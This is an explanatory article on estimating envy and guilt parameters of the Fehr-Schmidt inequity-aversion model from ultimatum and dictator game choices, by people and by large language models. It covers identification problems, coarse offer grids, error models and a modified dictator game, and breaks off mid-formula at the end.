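# Estimating inequity aversion in language models from the ultimatum game

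## The ultimatum game, the Fehr-Schmidt model and how a language model plays

In the ultimatum game, a bargaining experiment, one player (the proposer) suggests how to split a sum of money with another (the responder). If the responder accepts, both receive their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. Economists have used the game to study fairness since the early 1980s. They estimate how strongly people dislike unequal outcomes from the choices they make in the game, often using a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). Since 2024, researchers have applied the same formula to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have interpreted the results as evidence about the models' concern for others.

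Suppose a model offers half the money as proposer and accepts much less than half as responder. These choices could reflect concern for the other player and little aversion to coming off worse. But a purely selfish proposer would also offer half if it expected the responder to reject anything less.

### What people do

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first experiment on the game, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Standard theory predicts that if both players care only about their own money, the responder will accept any positive offer, because rejecting it leaves them with nothing. The proposer will foresee this, offer the smallest coin available and keep the rest.

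Hardly anyone in the experiment played that way. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, report that the average offer was 37% of the sum and that seven of the 21 proposers offered exactly half. When the players came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

Later experiments found somewhat higher offers. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) gives a typical range of 40 to 50% of the sum. Responders almost always accept such offers, but the acceptance rate drops quickly towards zero for offers below 20%. Fehr and Schmidt pooled 875 offers from earlier studies and found that 71% were between 40 and 50%, and fewer than 4% were below 20%.

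Rejections are harder to reconcile with selfishness than generous offers are. A responder who rejects 2 dollars out of 10 gives up 2 dollars to deprive the proposer of 8. Güth and Kocher point out that a wish for efficient outcomes cannot explain this either, because the rejection destroys the whole sum. People reject low offers often enough that a proposer earns the most by offering about 40% or half, so selfish and generous proposers can make the same offer.

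### Taking away the veto, and asking about every offer

Economists separate the two motives with the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other cannot reject the split. A selfish divider therefore keeps everything. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022), a review of this literature, reports that the amounts people give cluster at nothing and at half. It also cites an analysis of more than 3,500 dividers who gave away 30.8% on average, even though all of them had correctly identified the choice that would earn them the most.

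Comparing a player's offers in the dictator and ultimatum games shows roughly how much of an ultimatum offer guards against rejection. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) made this comparison for ten language models, and only five offered more when the other side could reject. The other five behaved oddly for selfish players, who should give nothing in the dictator game and something in the ultimatum game. We therefore shouldn't assume that every model distinguishes between the games or acts on the difference.

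In ordinary play, a responder decides only on the offer they receive. Few proposers offer 10 or 20%, so experimenters learn little about how people respond to such offers. The strategy method avoids this problem by asking the responder for a decision on every possible offer before they learn the actual one. It goes back to the game theorist Reinhard Selten, whose original version was much more laborious. As Brandts and Charness (2011) describe it in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, subjects first gained experience by playing normally, then wrote down a complete plan, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise.

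A shorter method is to ask the responder only for the lowest offer they would accept, called the acceptance threshold. This assumes that someone who accepts 3 dollars would also accept 4. Güth and Kocher report that most responders behave this way, although a few reject the rare offers of more than half the money.

It is not quite settled whether people answer differently when they decide in advance. Brandts and Charness surveyed earlier comparisons and found more punishment when subjects reacted to an actual move, which would mean the strategy method understates rejections. *Strategy vs. direct-response method*, an online experiment with over 8,000 participants, found no apparent change in the second player's preferences in a small ultimatum game and a related cooperation game.

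### The Fehr-Schmidt model

Fehr and Schmidt wanted a single account of people who reject unfair offers in bargaining and yet behave selfishly in competitive markets. Their answer was a utility function, a formula that scores each outcome for a player, who then picks the outcome with the highest score. For two players it reads:

U = own payoff − alpha × max(other's payoff − own payoff, 0) − beta × max(own payoff − other's payoff, 0)

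"max(…, 0)" equals the difference when it is positive and zero otherwise, so at most one of the two penalties applies to any outcome. Alpha, the envy parameter, is how much utility the player loses for each dollar they are behind the other player, and beta, the guilt parameter, is how much they lose for each dollar they are ahead. A player with both parameters at zero is the selfish player of standard theory.

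Fehr and Schmidt assume that beta is no greater than alpha, because people seem to mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They base this on an earlier study in which subjects ranked pairs of payoffs. They also assume that beta is not negative, which leaves out people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt think such people exist but expected them to have almost no effect on the outcomes of the experiments they were explaining.

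The last restriction is that beta is below 1. At a beta of 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player, since the transfer costs one dollar and narrows the gap by two. At a beta of 1, that player would be willing to throw a dollar away to shrink the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. Alpha has no upper limit. With an alpha of 4, a player who is behind would be willing to pay a dollar to reduce the other's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

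An example shows how the pieces fit together. Let the sum be 10 dollars, the proposed split 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder, and let both players have an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 0.25. (Economists have reported values of this order for people, though they dispute the estimates.) The gap is 6 dollars. The proposer is ahead, so only beta counts:

8 − 0.25 × 6 = 8 − 1.5 = 6.5

The responder is behind, so only alpha counts:

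2 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 − 3 = −1

If the responder rejects, both players get zero dollars, so there is no gap and both have a utility of zero. That is better for the responder than the −1 from accepting, so the responder rejects and the proposer gets a utility of zero instead of 6.5. With a 7/3 split, the gap is only 4 dollars, the responder's utility is 3 − 2 = 1, and the responder accepts. The break-even offer is 2.50 dollars.

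The proposer in this example would score 6 from the 7/3 split and only 5 from an equal one, so guilt at this level is too weak to make anyone share equally for its own sake. If such a proposer offers 3 or 5 dollars, it is because the responder can reject the offer.

The formula defines inequity aversion as a dislike of payoff gaps in either direction. The literature that Capraro and colleagues review describes three related preferences. Altruism puts a positive weight on the other player's payoff whatever the gap, so an altruistic responder would gladly accept 2 dollars when the proposer gets 8. A player who cares about total payoff prefers the outcome with the largest sum, so they would never reject an offer but would be indifferent to how the money is divided. A reciprocal player responds to perceived kindness with kindness and to perceived hostility with hostility, so they might reject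 an 8/2 split proposed by a person but accept the same split from a roll of dice.

Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that intentions matter but leave them out of the formula to keep it tractable. They also take equality as the natural reference point, because laboratory subjects arrive as equals and receive their roles at random. It is less obvious that equality is the right reference point when a language model splits money with a person or advises one, so using it there is an assumption.

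### Turning a language model into a player

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) ran the first simulations of the ultimatum game with language models in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, which first circulated in 2022. They wanted to know whether a model could predict what people do. Their prompts described a named proposer, say Mr. Wagner, who had 10 dollars and offered some of it to a named responder, say Ms. Huang. Each prompt ended just before the responder's decision, and they recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to "accept" and "reject". They repeated this for every whole-dollar offer from 0 to 10 and for 10,000 pairs of names.

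The largest of the five OpenAI models in this test came close to human acceptance rates, while smaller ones gave much the same answer whatever the offer. The large model's answers also varied with the players' names. It gave a 60% chance that a man would accept 2 dollars from a woman, but a 20% chance that a woman would accept the same offer from a man. These results show how the model expects a named person such as Ms. Huang to respond, not what it would choose if the money were its own.

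Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, address the model as the player. Their system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, explains the rules for one role only and fixes the format of the answer. A second message then starts the turn. A proposer learns how much money it has and names an offer in whole dollars. A responder learns the sum and the offer, then accepts or rejects. There is no second player, so nobody answers the proposer's offer. The responder faces a range of offers in separate prompts, which amounts to the strategy method. Unlike a person in a human session, though, the model can't look back at its earlier answers to keep them consistent.

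Ross and colleagues also required each model to pass a competence test on working out what both players would receive. Six of their nine models, all from 2023 and early 2024, gave valid answers more than 80% of the time and went on to the analysis. The test checks arithmetic, and Ross and colleagues concede that a model could pass it and still misunderstand the game.

They asked a model each question 100 times at a temperature of 1. A language model writes by drawing each word from a list of candidates with different probabilities, and temperature controls how random the draw is. At 0 the model always picks the most likely word, and at 1 it uses its own probabilities unchanged. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same basic design, with 100 repetitions, a temperature of 1 and sums from 2 to 10.

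The exact temperature seems to matter little. Ross and colleagues saw no significant shift in strategy at temperature zero, and Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025), in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, found minimal differences between 0.2 and 0.8. How the repeated answers are interpreted matters more. A hundred answers from one model show how reliably it gives a certain answer to a certain prompt, and they can't be treated as answers from a hundred subjects. Even if the answers vary little, they may change when the prompt does.

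Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, used a more conversational set-up. In some prompts they told the model that it had money to divide with a person or another AI model; in others a user asked for advice on what to propose. For the responder's role, they asked directly for the lowest acceptable share. The sums ranged from 10 to 10,000 dollars, and each repetition started with a fresh copy of the model. They reduced the repetitions per prompt from 100 to 50 because the answers varied little, and discarded incomplete answers and answers whose two shares did not add up to the total. As in the other studies, the dollars were hypothetical, which may affect the choices.

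Five of their six models were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop; GPT-5 mini was the exception. Averaged over all sums and pairings, the results were:

| Model | Average offer (% of the sum) | Average lowest acceptable share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
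| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

GPT-5 mini plays close to the selfish prediction in both roles. On average, Llama 3.3 70B offers nearly half and would accept as little as a tenth, but its answers differ widely between prompts. GPT-4's offers also averaged nearly half (46%) in the experiment by Ross and colleagues, but they hardly varied. The models in that study generally accepted lower offers than people do. Taken at face value, near-equal offers and low acceptance thresholds suggest a large beta and a small alpha, the reverse of the ordering that Fehr and Schmidt assumed.

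The last two rows of the table fit the formula even less well. A proposer who gives away 6 dollars of 10 keeps 4, which is 2 dollars less than the responder gets, so the proposer's utility is 4 − 2 × alpha. An equal split would give the proposer a utility of 5, and under the model every responder accepts it. So no permitted values of alpha and beta lead a proposer to offer more than half.

Many of the explanations that the models wrote alongside their choices described rejection as the main danger and recommended giving up money to avoid it. When the explanations mentioned fairness, it was mostly as a way of getting the offer accepted. In the revised abstract of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that even the offers they call "altruistic" reflect acceptance risk. If so, a high offer is evidence of how the model predicts the responder will act, and much weaker evidence of concern for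 the responder's payoff. But the explanations are also model output, and Araujo and Uhlig caution that they do not reliably show how a model arrived at its offer.

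## What rejected offers reveal about envy

A responder moves last, so it doesn't have to predict anyone's reaction. When the offer is below half the sum, the responder's choice in the Fehr-Schmidt model depends on a single unknown, alpha. Rejections are therefore more direct evidence about preferences than offers are, although they often leave a wide range of possible alphas.

### From the threshold to alpha

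Call the sum P and the offer s, with s below half of P. The proposer keeps P − s, which puts the responder P − 2s behind. Accepting gives the responder a utility of

s − alpha × (P − 2s)

and rejecting gives zero. At the acceptance threshold the responder is indifferent, so the expression equals zero there, and solving for alpha gives

alpha = s / (P − 2s)

The responder in the earlier example broke even at 2.50 dollars out of 10. The formula returns 2.5 / (10 − 5) = 0.5, which is the alpha that the example assumed. Solving the same equation for the threshold as a share of the sum gives

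s / P = alpha / (1 + 2 × alpha)

Fehr and Schmidt prove that a responder accepts every offer above this share and rejects every offer below it. The formula for the threshold does not include P, the amount being divided, so the model predicts the same threshold share for 10 dollars as for 10,000.

| Alpha | Acceptance threshold (% of the sum) | Proposer's loss per dollar the responder gives up, at the threshold |
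|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.33 | 20 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 3.00 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 33 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 44 | 1.25 |
| 24.5 | 49 | 1.04 |

The last column is the highest price the responder will pay to punish the proposer. With an alpha of 1, for example, a responder gives up a dollar only if the proposer loses at least two.

Fairly small alphas produce substantial thresholds, but no alpha produces a threshold of 50%, so alpha grows without limit as the threshold approaches that point. Moving the threshold from 20% to 21% raises alpha from 0.33 to 0.36. Moving it from 45% to 46% raises alpha from 4.5 to 5.75, and at 49% alpha is 24.5. Two responders who would behave almost identically in any real game can therefore have very different alphas.

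The same curvature distorts averages. Suppose one responder has a threshold of 10% and another a threshold of 45%. Their alphas are 0.125 and 4.5, which average 2.31, but their average threshold of 27.5% corresponds to an alpha of only 0.61. The average alpha therefore differs by a factor of nearly four depending on whether researchers average before or after applying the formula. The median is safer because alpha always rises with the threshold, so the responder in the middle on one measure is also in the middle on the other.

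### Whole-dollar offers

The formula needs the exact offer at which the responder is indifferent, and experiments rarely show it. If offers come in whole dollars, a researcher sees the highest offer that the responder rejects and the lowest one that the responder accepts, and the indifference point can be anywhere between them. For a sum of 10 dollars, the choices narrow alpha down as follows:

| Lowest accepted offer | Range of alpha | Alpha at the midpoint |
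|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 to 0.125 | 0.06 |
| $2 | 0.125 to 0.33 | 0.21 |
| $3 | 0.33 to 0.75 | 0.50 |
| $4 | 0.75 to 2 | 1.17 |
| $5 | 2 upwards | none |

Economists call a parameter identified if different values of it would produce different choices. Here the data identify only a range for alpha. A responder with an alpha of 0.8 and one with an alpha of 1.9 both reject 3 dollars and accept 4, so repeating the game with the same offers will not distinguish them.

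Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, faced this problem with human subjects. They asked each responder about all 21 whole-pound divisions of 20 pounds and placed the indifference point halfway between the highest rejected and the lowest accepted offer. They call this choice "somewhat arbitrary" but harmless for their purposes, because their main tests use only the ranking of subjects by alpha, which is the same for any point within the range. The choice does matter for estimating how large alpha is.

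Ross and colleagues and *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* both put the lowest accepted offer into the formula, which always gives the highest alpha consistent with the responder's choices. For example, a responder who rejects 0 dollars and accepts 1 has an alpha between 0 and 1 / (P − 2), where P is the sum in dollars. The formula gives an alpha of 0.125 when the sum is 10 dollars and 1 when the sum is 3 dollars. When the sum is 2 dollars, an offer of 1 dollar is an equal split, which a responder with any alpha would accept, so the formula divides by zero and gives no value.

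A purely selfish responder can also reject an offer of zero and accept every larger offer, since accepting and rejecting zero both leave it with nothing. Fehr and Schmidt mention in a footnote that this is one equilibrium of the selfish game when money comes in smallest units. So a responder with no envy gets an alpha of 0.125 or 1, depending on the sum being divided. An alpha of 1 ordinarily means that the responder rejects anything less than a third of the sum.

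Smaller steps between possible offers narrow the range of alpha consistent with a responder's choices. Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008), in *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, let proposers offer any whole number of points out of 100. A responder who rejects zero but accepts one point then has an alpha between 0 and about 0.01.

### Responders who accept or reject everything

Some responders accept every offer on the list. If the list includes an offer of zero, their alpha cannot be positive, because a responder who even slightly disliked being behind would rather both players got nothing than let the proposer keep the whole sum. Their alpha could be negative, which would mean that they are pleased when a better-off player gets more. Blanco and colleagues recorded such subjects as having an alpha of zero but acknowledged that the true value may be lower. If the list starts at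 1 dollar, small positive values are possible too.

At the other end, a responder may reject everything below an equal split, which gives a minimum for alpha but no maximum. In the 20-pound game, rejecting an offer of 9 pounds puts the minimum at 4.5, and Blanco and colleagues used this figure for all such subjects. These end cases are common, with nine of their 61 subjects having a recorded alpha of zero and eight having one of 4.5 or more. A mean alpha for the group would depend heavily on the value the researchers chose for those eight.

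Under the inequity aversion model, even the most envious responder accepts an equal split. Ross and colleagues report that one language model, Llama 2 13B, rejected all offers, and they describe its alpha as "extremely large". If "all offers" includes equal splits, no alpha fits, and a misreading of the rules or a fixed habit of answering "reject" would be a more likely explanation than extreme envy.

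Some responders have no single turning point and might reject 2 dollars, accept 3 and reject 4. Eleven of the 72 people in the experiment by Blanco and colleagues had no unique turning point in either the ultimatum game or a second game, and the main analysis leaves them out. A language model that answers each offer in a separate conversation could easily produce this pattern.

### Responders who make errors

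People and language models sometimes accept an offer on one occasion and reject it on another. A random-utility model allows for this by adding noise to the utility of each option, so that the better option is the more likely choice but not a certain one. With the most common assumption about the noise, the probability of acceptance follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + exp(−U / mu))

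U is the utility of accepting, s − alpha × (P − 2s), and exp is the exponential function. The error parameter mu sets the amount of noise. When mu is close to zero, the curve is almost a step at the acceptance threshold, and when mu is very large, every decision is close to a coin toss. At the threshold, U is zero and the probability of accepting is one half.

Errors alone can produce the same rejections as envy. For a selfish responder, U equals the offer, so rejecting a small offer by mistake loses little and happens more often than rejecting a large one. *Inequality aversion and stochastic decision-making*, a study of Zimbabwean villagers, gives decision error as a rival explanation for rejected small offers. Goeree and Holt, in *Asymmetric Inequality Aversion and Noisy Behavior in Alternating-Offer Bargaining Games*, describe a similar overlap in games with two rounds of offers, where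 a selfish first player should offer whatever would be left to divide after a rejection. Fairness and randomness both weaken the link between the offer and that remainder.

Noise can explain only some rejections. Fischbacher and colleagues point out that, in the logistic model, a selfish responder rejects an offer of zero half the time and any positive offer less often. With 100 points to divide and a mu of 4, one of the values they use for illustration, the rejection rate would be about 22% for an offer of 5 points and 8% for an offer of 10. If the model is right, a responder who rejects a positive offer more than half the time must therefore have a positive alpha.

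Measuring alpha takes offers of more than one size. Suppose a responder accepts 2 dollars out of 10 in 27% of trials. An alpha of 0.5 with a mu of 1 predicts this rate, but so does an alpha of 1 with a mu of 4. A responder with the second pair of values is more envious and much more erratic than one with the first. An offer of 4 dollars distinguishes them, since the first responder would accept it 95% of the time and the second only 62%.

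The reason is easier to see in the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of accepting divided by the probability of rejecting. In this model they form a straight line:

log-odds of accepting = [(1 + 2 × alpha) × s − alpha × P] / mu

The line crosses zero at the acceptance threshold, which gives alpha. Once alpha is known, the slope gives mu. A single offer gives only one point on the line, so estimating both parameters takes at least two offers at different levels. Further offers test whether the relationship is linear.

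Noise even helps with the whole-dollar problem. In the example with an alpha of 0.5 and a mu of 1, the acceptance rates are 27% at 2 dollars and 73% at 3 dollars. A logistic fit places the threshold at 2.50 dollars, an amount nobody offered, and recovers the correct alpha. The studies of language models that take the lowest offer accepted more than 50% of the time as the threshold would use 3 dollars and report an alpha of 0.75.

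That rule uses only which side of 50% each acceptance rate falls on. Raising mu to 4 in the same example changes the acceptance rates to 44% at 2 dollars and 56% at 3 dollars. The responder now accepts or rejects these offers almost at random, yet the reported alpha is still 0.75. The rule also stops at the first offer that passes, so a model that went on to reject a higher offer would receive the same alpha as one that didn't. Resampling the answers to obtain a margin of error, as Ross and colleagues do, can't fix this. If every resample has the same switching point, the margin is zero even though the true alpha could be anywhere in the range.

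A logistic fit requires some variation in the answers to repeated offers. At a temperature of zero there is none, so acceptance jumps from never to always between two neighbouring offers, and the researcher can still only place the threshold somewhere between them.

We also can't distinguish error from differences between people using a single curve for a whole group. If 40% of the group accept an offer of 30% of the sum, each member might be accepting it 40% of the time, or 40% of them might have an alpha below 0.75 and accept it every time. Blanco and colleagues make this point about the error parameter in their own group-level fit. Repeated answers from one language model to one prompt avoid the ambiguity, but pooling answers to differently worded prompts brings it back.

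Field data can contain few low offers, which this kind of estimate needs. *More Fair Play in an Ultimatum Game after Resettlement in Zimbabwe* (Kohler, 2013) estimated noise together with a related form of inequity aversion, using games between 117 pairs of villagers. Only 13 of the 117 offers were below 30% of the sum, and responders rejected six of them. The model compensated by also using the offers, on the assumption that proposers anticipate rejections. In comparisons within each region, the differences between groups of villagers that were significant in the fitted model were not significant in the raw offers and rejections, and vice versa. Such estimates depend a good deal on the model's assumptions.

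Fischbacher and colleagues also separated envy from error by adding a second responder. If both accept, chance decides which of them gets the offer. A selfish responder who makes errors now gives up less money on average by rejecting, because the other responder might have won it anyway, so rejections should become more frequent. An envious responder has much less reason to reject, because the proposer may still get the unequal split, so rejections should become rarer. In experiments with 238 students in Zurich, responders became much less willing to reject a given offer when they had competitors. The average accepted share fell from 42% of the sum with one responder to roughly 20% with two. Selfishness plus error can't explain that change in the responders' behaviour, but Fischbacher and colleagues still needed decision errors alongside fairness to explain the results when two proposers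 competed.

### Rejections and the guilt parameter

None of these methods measures beta. A responder who is offered half the sum or less is never ahead, so responders with betas of 0 and 0.9 make the same choices if they have the same alpha.

Offers above half put the responder ahead, and the utility of accepting becomes s − beta × (2s − P). If beta is below 1, this is positive for every such offer, so a responder who makes no errors accepts them all and again reveals nothing about beta. Rejecting 7 dollars out of 10 would require a beta above 1.75. Seven subjects in the experiment by Blanco and colleagues consistently rejected offers above some threshold higher than half, which implies a beta greater than 1. But they could be almost certain that no proposer would make such an offer, so rejecting it was very unlikely to cost them any money.

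If responders sometimes make errors, offers above half reveal a little about beta, but not enough to be of much use. Suppose the responder gets 8 dollars out of 10 and mu is 1. The model predicts acceptance 99.97% of the time with a beta of 0 and 98.8% of the time with a beta of 0.6. A hundred answers would contain about one rejection with a beta of 0.6 and usually none with a beta of 0. To measure beta, researchers have to look at players who are ahead and can give some of their money away, who in the ultimatum game are the proposers.

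## Why ultimatum offers do not reveal guilt

Guilt affects how attractive each possible offer is to a proposer, but so does the risk of rejection.

### The proposer's problem

Let the sum be 1, so that s is now the share offered. If the responder accepts a share below half, the proposer keeps 1 − s and is 1 − 2s ahead, which gives a utility of

(1 − s) − beta × (1 − 2s)

Collecting the terms in s turns this into

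(1 − beta) + (2 × beta − 1) × s

Up to an equal split, the slope of the proposer's utility with respect to the accepted offer is 2 × beta − 1, so utility rises with the offer when beta is above 0.5 and falls when beta is below 0.5. Beyond an equal split, a higher offer lowers every proposer's utility because it leaves them with less money and further behind the responder.

Fehr and Schmidt show that a proposer with a beta above 0.5 gains utility by raising the offer up to an equal split, which the responder is certain to accept, so this proposer offers half whatever they believe about smaller offers. A proposer with a beta below 0.5 would like to keep everything and offers only as much as acceptance requires. If they know that the responder has an alpha of 0.5, they offer the responder's acceptance threshold, 25% of the sum, whether their own beta is 0 or 0.4. When beta is below 0.5, the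 size of the offer therefore depends on the responder's envy and not on the proposer's guilt.

Proposers usually have to guess the threshold. Since a rejection gives them a utility of zero, the expected utility of an offer is

believed chance of acceptance × [(1 − s) − beta × (1 − 2s)]

Suppose that three proposers with different betas are dividing 10 dollars and share the same belief. They think the chance of acceptance is 2.5 times the share offered, up to an offer of 40%, and that the responder accepts anything from 40% upwards. Their expected utilities are:

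| Offer | Believed chance of acceptance | Beta = 0 | Beta = 0.3 | Beta = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 50% | 4.00 | 3.10 | 2.20 |
| $3 | 75% | 5.25 | 4.35 | 3.45 |
| $4 | 100% | 6.00 | 5.40 | 4.80 |
| $5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The selfish proposer and the one with a beta of 0.3 both offer 4 dollars, and the one with a beta of 0.6 offers 5. Every proposer with this belief and a beta below 0.5 offers 4 dollars.

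Offers also depend on what the proposer believes the responder will accept. A selfish proposer who expects the responder to reject everything below half offers half, just like the proposer with a beta of 0.6. A proposer with a beta of 0.3 who expects the responder to accept any positive amount offers the smallest positive amount. If proposers make no errors, an offer below half therefore shows only that beta is no higher than 0.5, and an offer of half is consistent with any beta.

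Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, makes the same point with different utility functions. Some proposers in his example care only about their own payoff, and others maximise the product of the two players' payoffs, which is a strong form of fairness. Combining these two aims with three possible beliefs about acceptance gives six types of proposer, and four of them offer exactly half. The selfish ones offer a quarter if they think even an offer of nothing has a 50% chance of acceptance, and half under the other two beliefs.

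A proposer's beliefs about what the responder will accept could even explain offers above half. The Fehr-Schmidt model rules out such offers only if the proposer expects the responder to accept an equal split. For example, a selfish proposer with 10 dollars to divide might think the responder has a 50% chance of accepting 5 dollars and is certain to accept 6. Offering 5 dollars then has an expected payoff of 2.50 dollars, while offering 6 has a payoff of 4, so the proposer offers 6. A similar mistaken prediction could explain the average offers of over 60% that Araujo and Uhlig found for two small language models, but so could a failure to keep track of the payoffs.

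A proposer may also offer more to avoid the risk of rejection. If an offer of 3 dollars has an 80% chance of acceptance, a selfish proposer expects 5.60 dollars from it, more than the 5 dollars from an equal split. But if that proposer dislikes risk, they may still prefer the certain 5 dollars. The Fehr-Schmidt formula has no term for risk aversion, so a researcher who fits it to the offers would attribute this caution to guilt or to errors.

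### Assuming what proposers believe

Fehr and Schmidt derived values of beta from ultimatum offers, but they had to assume what proposers believed about responders. They assumed that 30% of responders accept anything, 30% insist on at least a quarter of the sum, 30% on at least a third and 10% on at least four-ninths, and that proposers know these proportions but not which kind of responder they face.

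A selfish proposer does best by offering a third, which 90% of these responders accept. The expected payoff is 90% of two-thirds, or 60% of the sum. Offering four-ninths would make acceptance certain but leave the proposer only 56%. A proposer with a beta above about 0.235 still prefers the higher offer because it also reduces guilt, and one with a beta above 0.5 offers half. So an offer identifies only which of three ranges the proposer's beta falls in.

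Even these ranges depend on the assumed responders. If 20% of them insisted on four-ninths and 20% on a third, a selfish proposer would earn an average of 53% of the sum by offering a third and 56% by offering four-ninths. Everyone with a beta below 0.5 would then offer four-ninths, and the boundary at 0.235 would disappear.

Blanco and colleagues chose not to measure beta this way, partly because offers depend on the proposer's beliefs and the ranges are coarse. They add that a fairly small number of demanding responders can make an equal split the best offer for a selfish proposer. This happened in their experiment, where offers of 6 to 9 pounds out of 20 were worth an average of 9.0 to 9.6 pounds to the proposer and an equal split was worth 10. If proposers had known the responders' thresholds, they should all have offered half, and their offers would have contained no information about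 beta. Researchers have nevertheless calculated betas for language models from ultimatum offers.

### What a dictator game leaves open

The dictator game removes the fear of rejection, and some people behave very differently without it. In *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas*, Capraro, Polukarov and colleagues (2018) had the same people play both games. About 20% of them offered half of 40 cents as ultimatum proposers but gave nothing in a dictator game in which they started with 30 cents and the recipient with 10. A beta below 0.5 together with a fear of rejection would explain both choices, although the paper describes these people as a problem for models of inequity aversion.

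If the divider makes no errors, however, a dictator game shows only whether beta is above or below 0.5. Each dollar given away narrows the gap by two dollars, so removing a dollar of inequality always costs the divider 50 cents. A divider with a beta above 0.5 is willing to pay this and gives half, while one with a lower beta gives nothing.

Fehr and Schmidt concede that this prediction is too extreme. In one experiment they cite, about 20% of dividers gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. They suggest that guilt may not be proportional to the lead. If each extra dollar of lead hurts more than the one before, a divider could give until reducing the lead further was no longer worth the money. This fits the intermediate gifts better, but a single beta would no longer describe the divider's guilt.

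Adding noise to the formula, as for responders in the previous section, can also explain intermediate gifts. The resulting random-utility model uses how often the divider chooses each split, which is more informative than a single best choice. It still can't recover beta when every split adds up to the same total.

To see why, compare each split with an equal one. If the divider keeps d dollars more than half, the recipient gets d dollars less than half and the gap is 2d. The divider's utility is higher than with an equal split by

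d − beta × 2d = −(2 × beta − 1) × d

If the divider instead keeps d dollars less than half, they are 2d behind, and their utility is lower than with an equal split by

d + alpha × 2d = (1 + 2 × alpha) × d

In the logistic model, the probability of each choice depends only on differences in utility divided by the error parameter mu. The parameters therefore affect the divider's choices only through two quantities:

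(2 × beta − 1) / mu and (1 + 2 × alpha) / mu

These two quantities cannot determine three unknown parameters. For example, they equal −0.4 and 2 for each of the following players:

| Player | Alpha | Beta | Mu |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |

Player A feels substantial guilt and no envy, while player D feels no guilt and strong envy. Yet each of the four players chooses to keep 8 dollars out of 10 rather than split equally 77% of the time, and chooses to keep 4 dollars and give 6 rather than split equally 12% of the time. Asking them more often would only measure the same two quantities more precisely. Repeating the questions with 100 dollars wouldn't help either, because the two options in each question would still have the same total.

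Estimating beta from such data requires a further assumption. Setting mu to 1, for example, would yield player B's parameters for all four players. But mu has the same units as the payoffs, so setting it to 1 means something different in dollars than in cents. Recording the same choices in cents and again setting mu to 1 would change the estimate of beta from 0.3 to 0.498 and give an alpha of −0.49.

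A weaker assumption is that the parameters fall within certain limits. If neither alpha nor beta can be negative, the choices in this example are consistent with any beta from 0 to 0.4. Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that beta is no greater than alpha lowers the upper limit to 0.33. A researcher could also estimate mu from a player's decisions as a responder and use that estimate for the same player's decisions as a divider, but this works only if the player is equally erratic in both roles.

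Responder data do not have the problem of a fixed total, because a rejection reduces the total payoff to zero. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Modig and colleagues, 2025) fits the Fehr-Schmidt model to language models' choices in dictator-style games. In any such fit, it matters whether the options within a question differ in total payoff.

### The modified dictator game

Blanco and colleagues measured beta with a dictator game in which the total varies. Each subject made 21 choices between two options. One option was always 20 pounds for the subject and nothing for the other person. The other gave both the same amount, which rose from 0 pounds each in the first choice to 20 pounds each in the last. If this game counted for payment, one of the 21 choices was drawn at random and both people were paid according to the option the subject had chosen.

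Write the unequal option as (20, 0) and the equal one as (x, x). The first has a utility of 20 − 20 × beta and the second a utility of x. A subject who is indifferent between them has

beta = 1 − x / 20

Someone indifferent between 20 pounds for themselves with nothing for the other player and 15 pounds each has a beta of 0.25. Someone who would accept as little as 5 pounds each instead has a beta of 0.75. Because the equal amounts rise in steps of a pound, the list places beta within a range of 0.05. A subject who prefers keeping all 20 pounds to 13 pounds each, but prefers 14 pounds each to keeping all 20, has a beta between 0.30 and 0.35, and Blanco and colleagues record the midpoint, 0.325.

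The two ends of the list need the same care as they did for alpha. Subjects who choose nothing for both players over (20, 0) may have a beta above 1, but Blanco and colleagues record it as 1. Those who choose (20, 0) over 20 pounds each, although the equal split would cost them nothing, may enjoy being ahead. Their beta could be negative, but it is recorded as 0. The top of the list would also reveal a language model that simply picks whichever option is equal, because it would choose nothing for both players and receive a beta of 1.

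The task can measure beta because it varies the price of equality. Choosing the equal split always removes a gap of 20 pounds, and it costs the subject 20 − x pounds. The subject therefore pays 5 pence for each pound of inequality removed when x is 19, and 75 pence when x is 5. Beta is the highest price they will pay, which is given by the point at which they switch. In a fixed-sum game, the price is always 50 pence.

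The list also separates guilt from noise. In the logistic model, the log-odds of choosing the equal split are

[x − 20 × (1 − beta)] / mu

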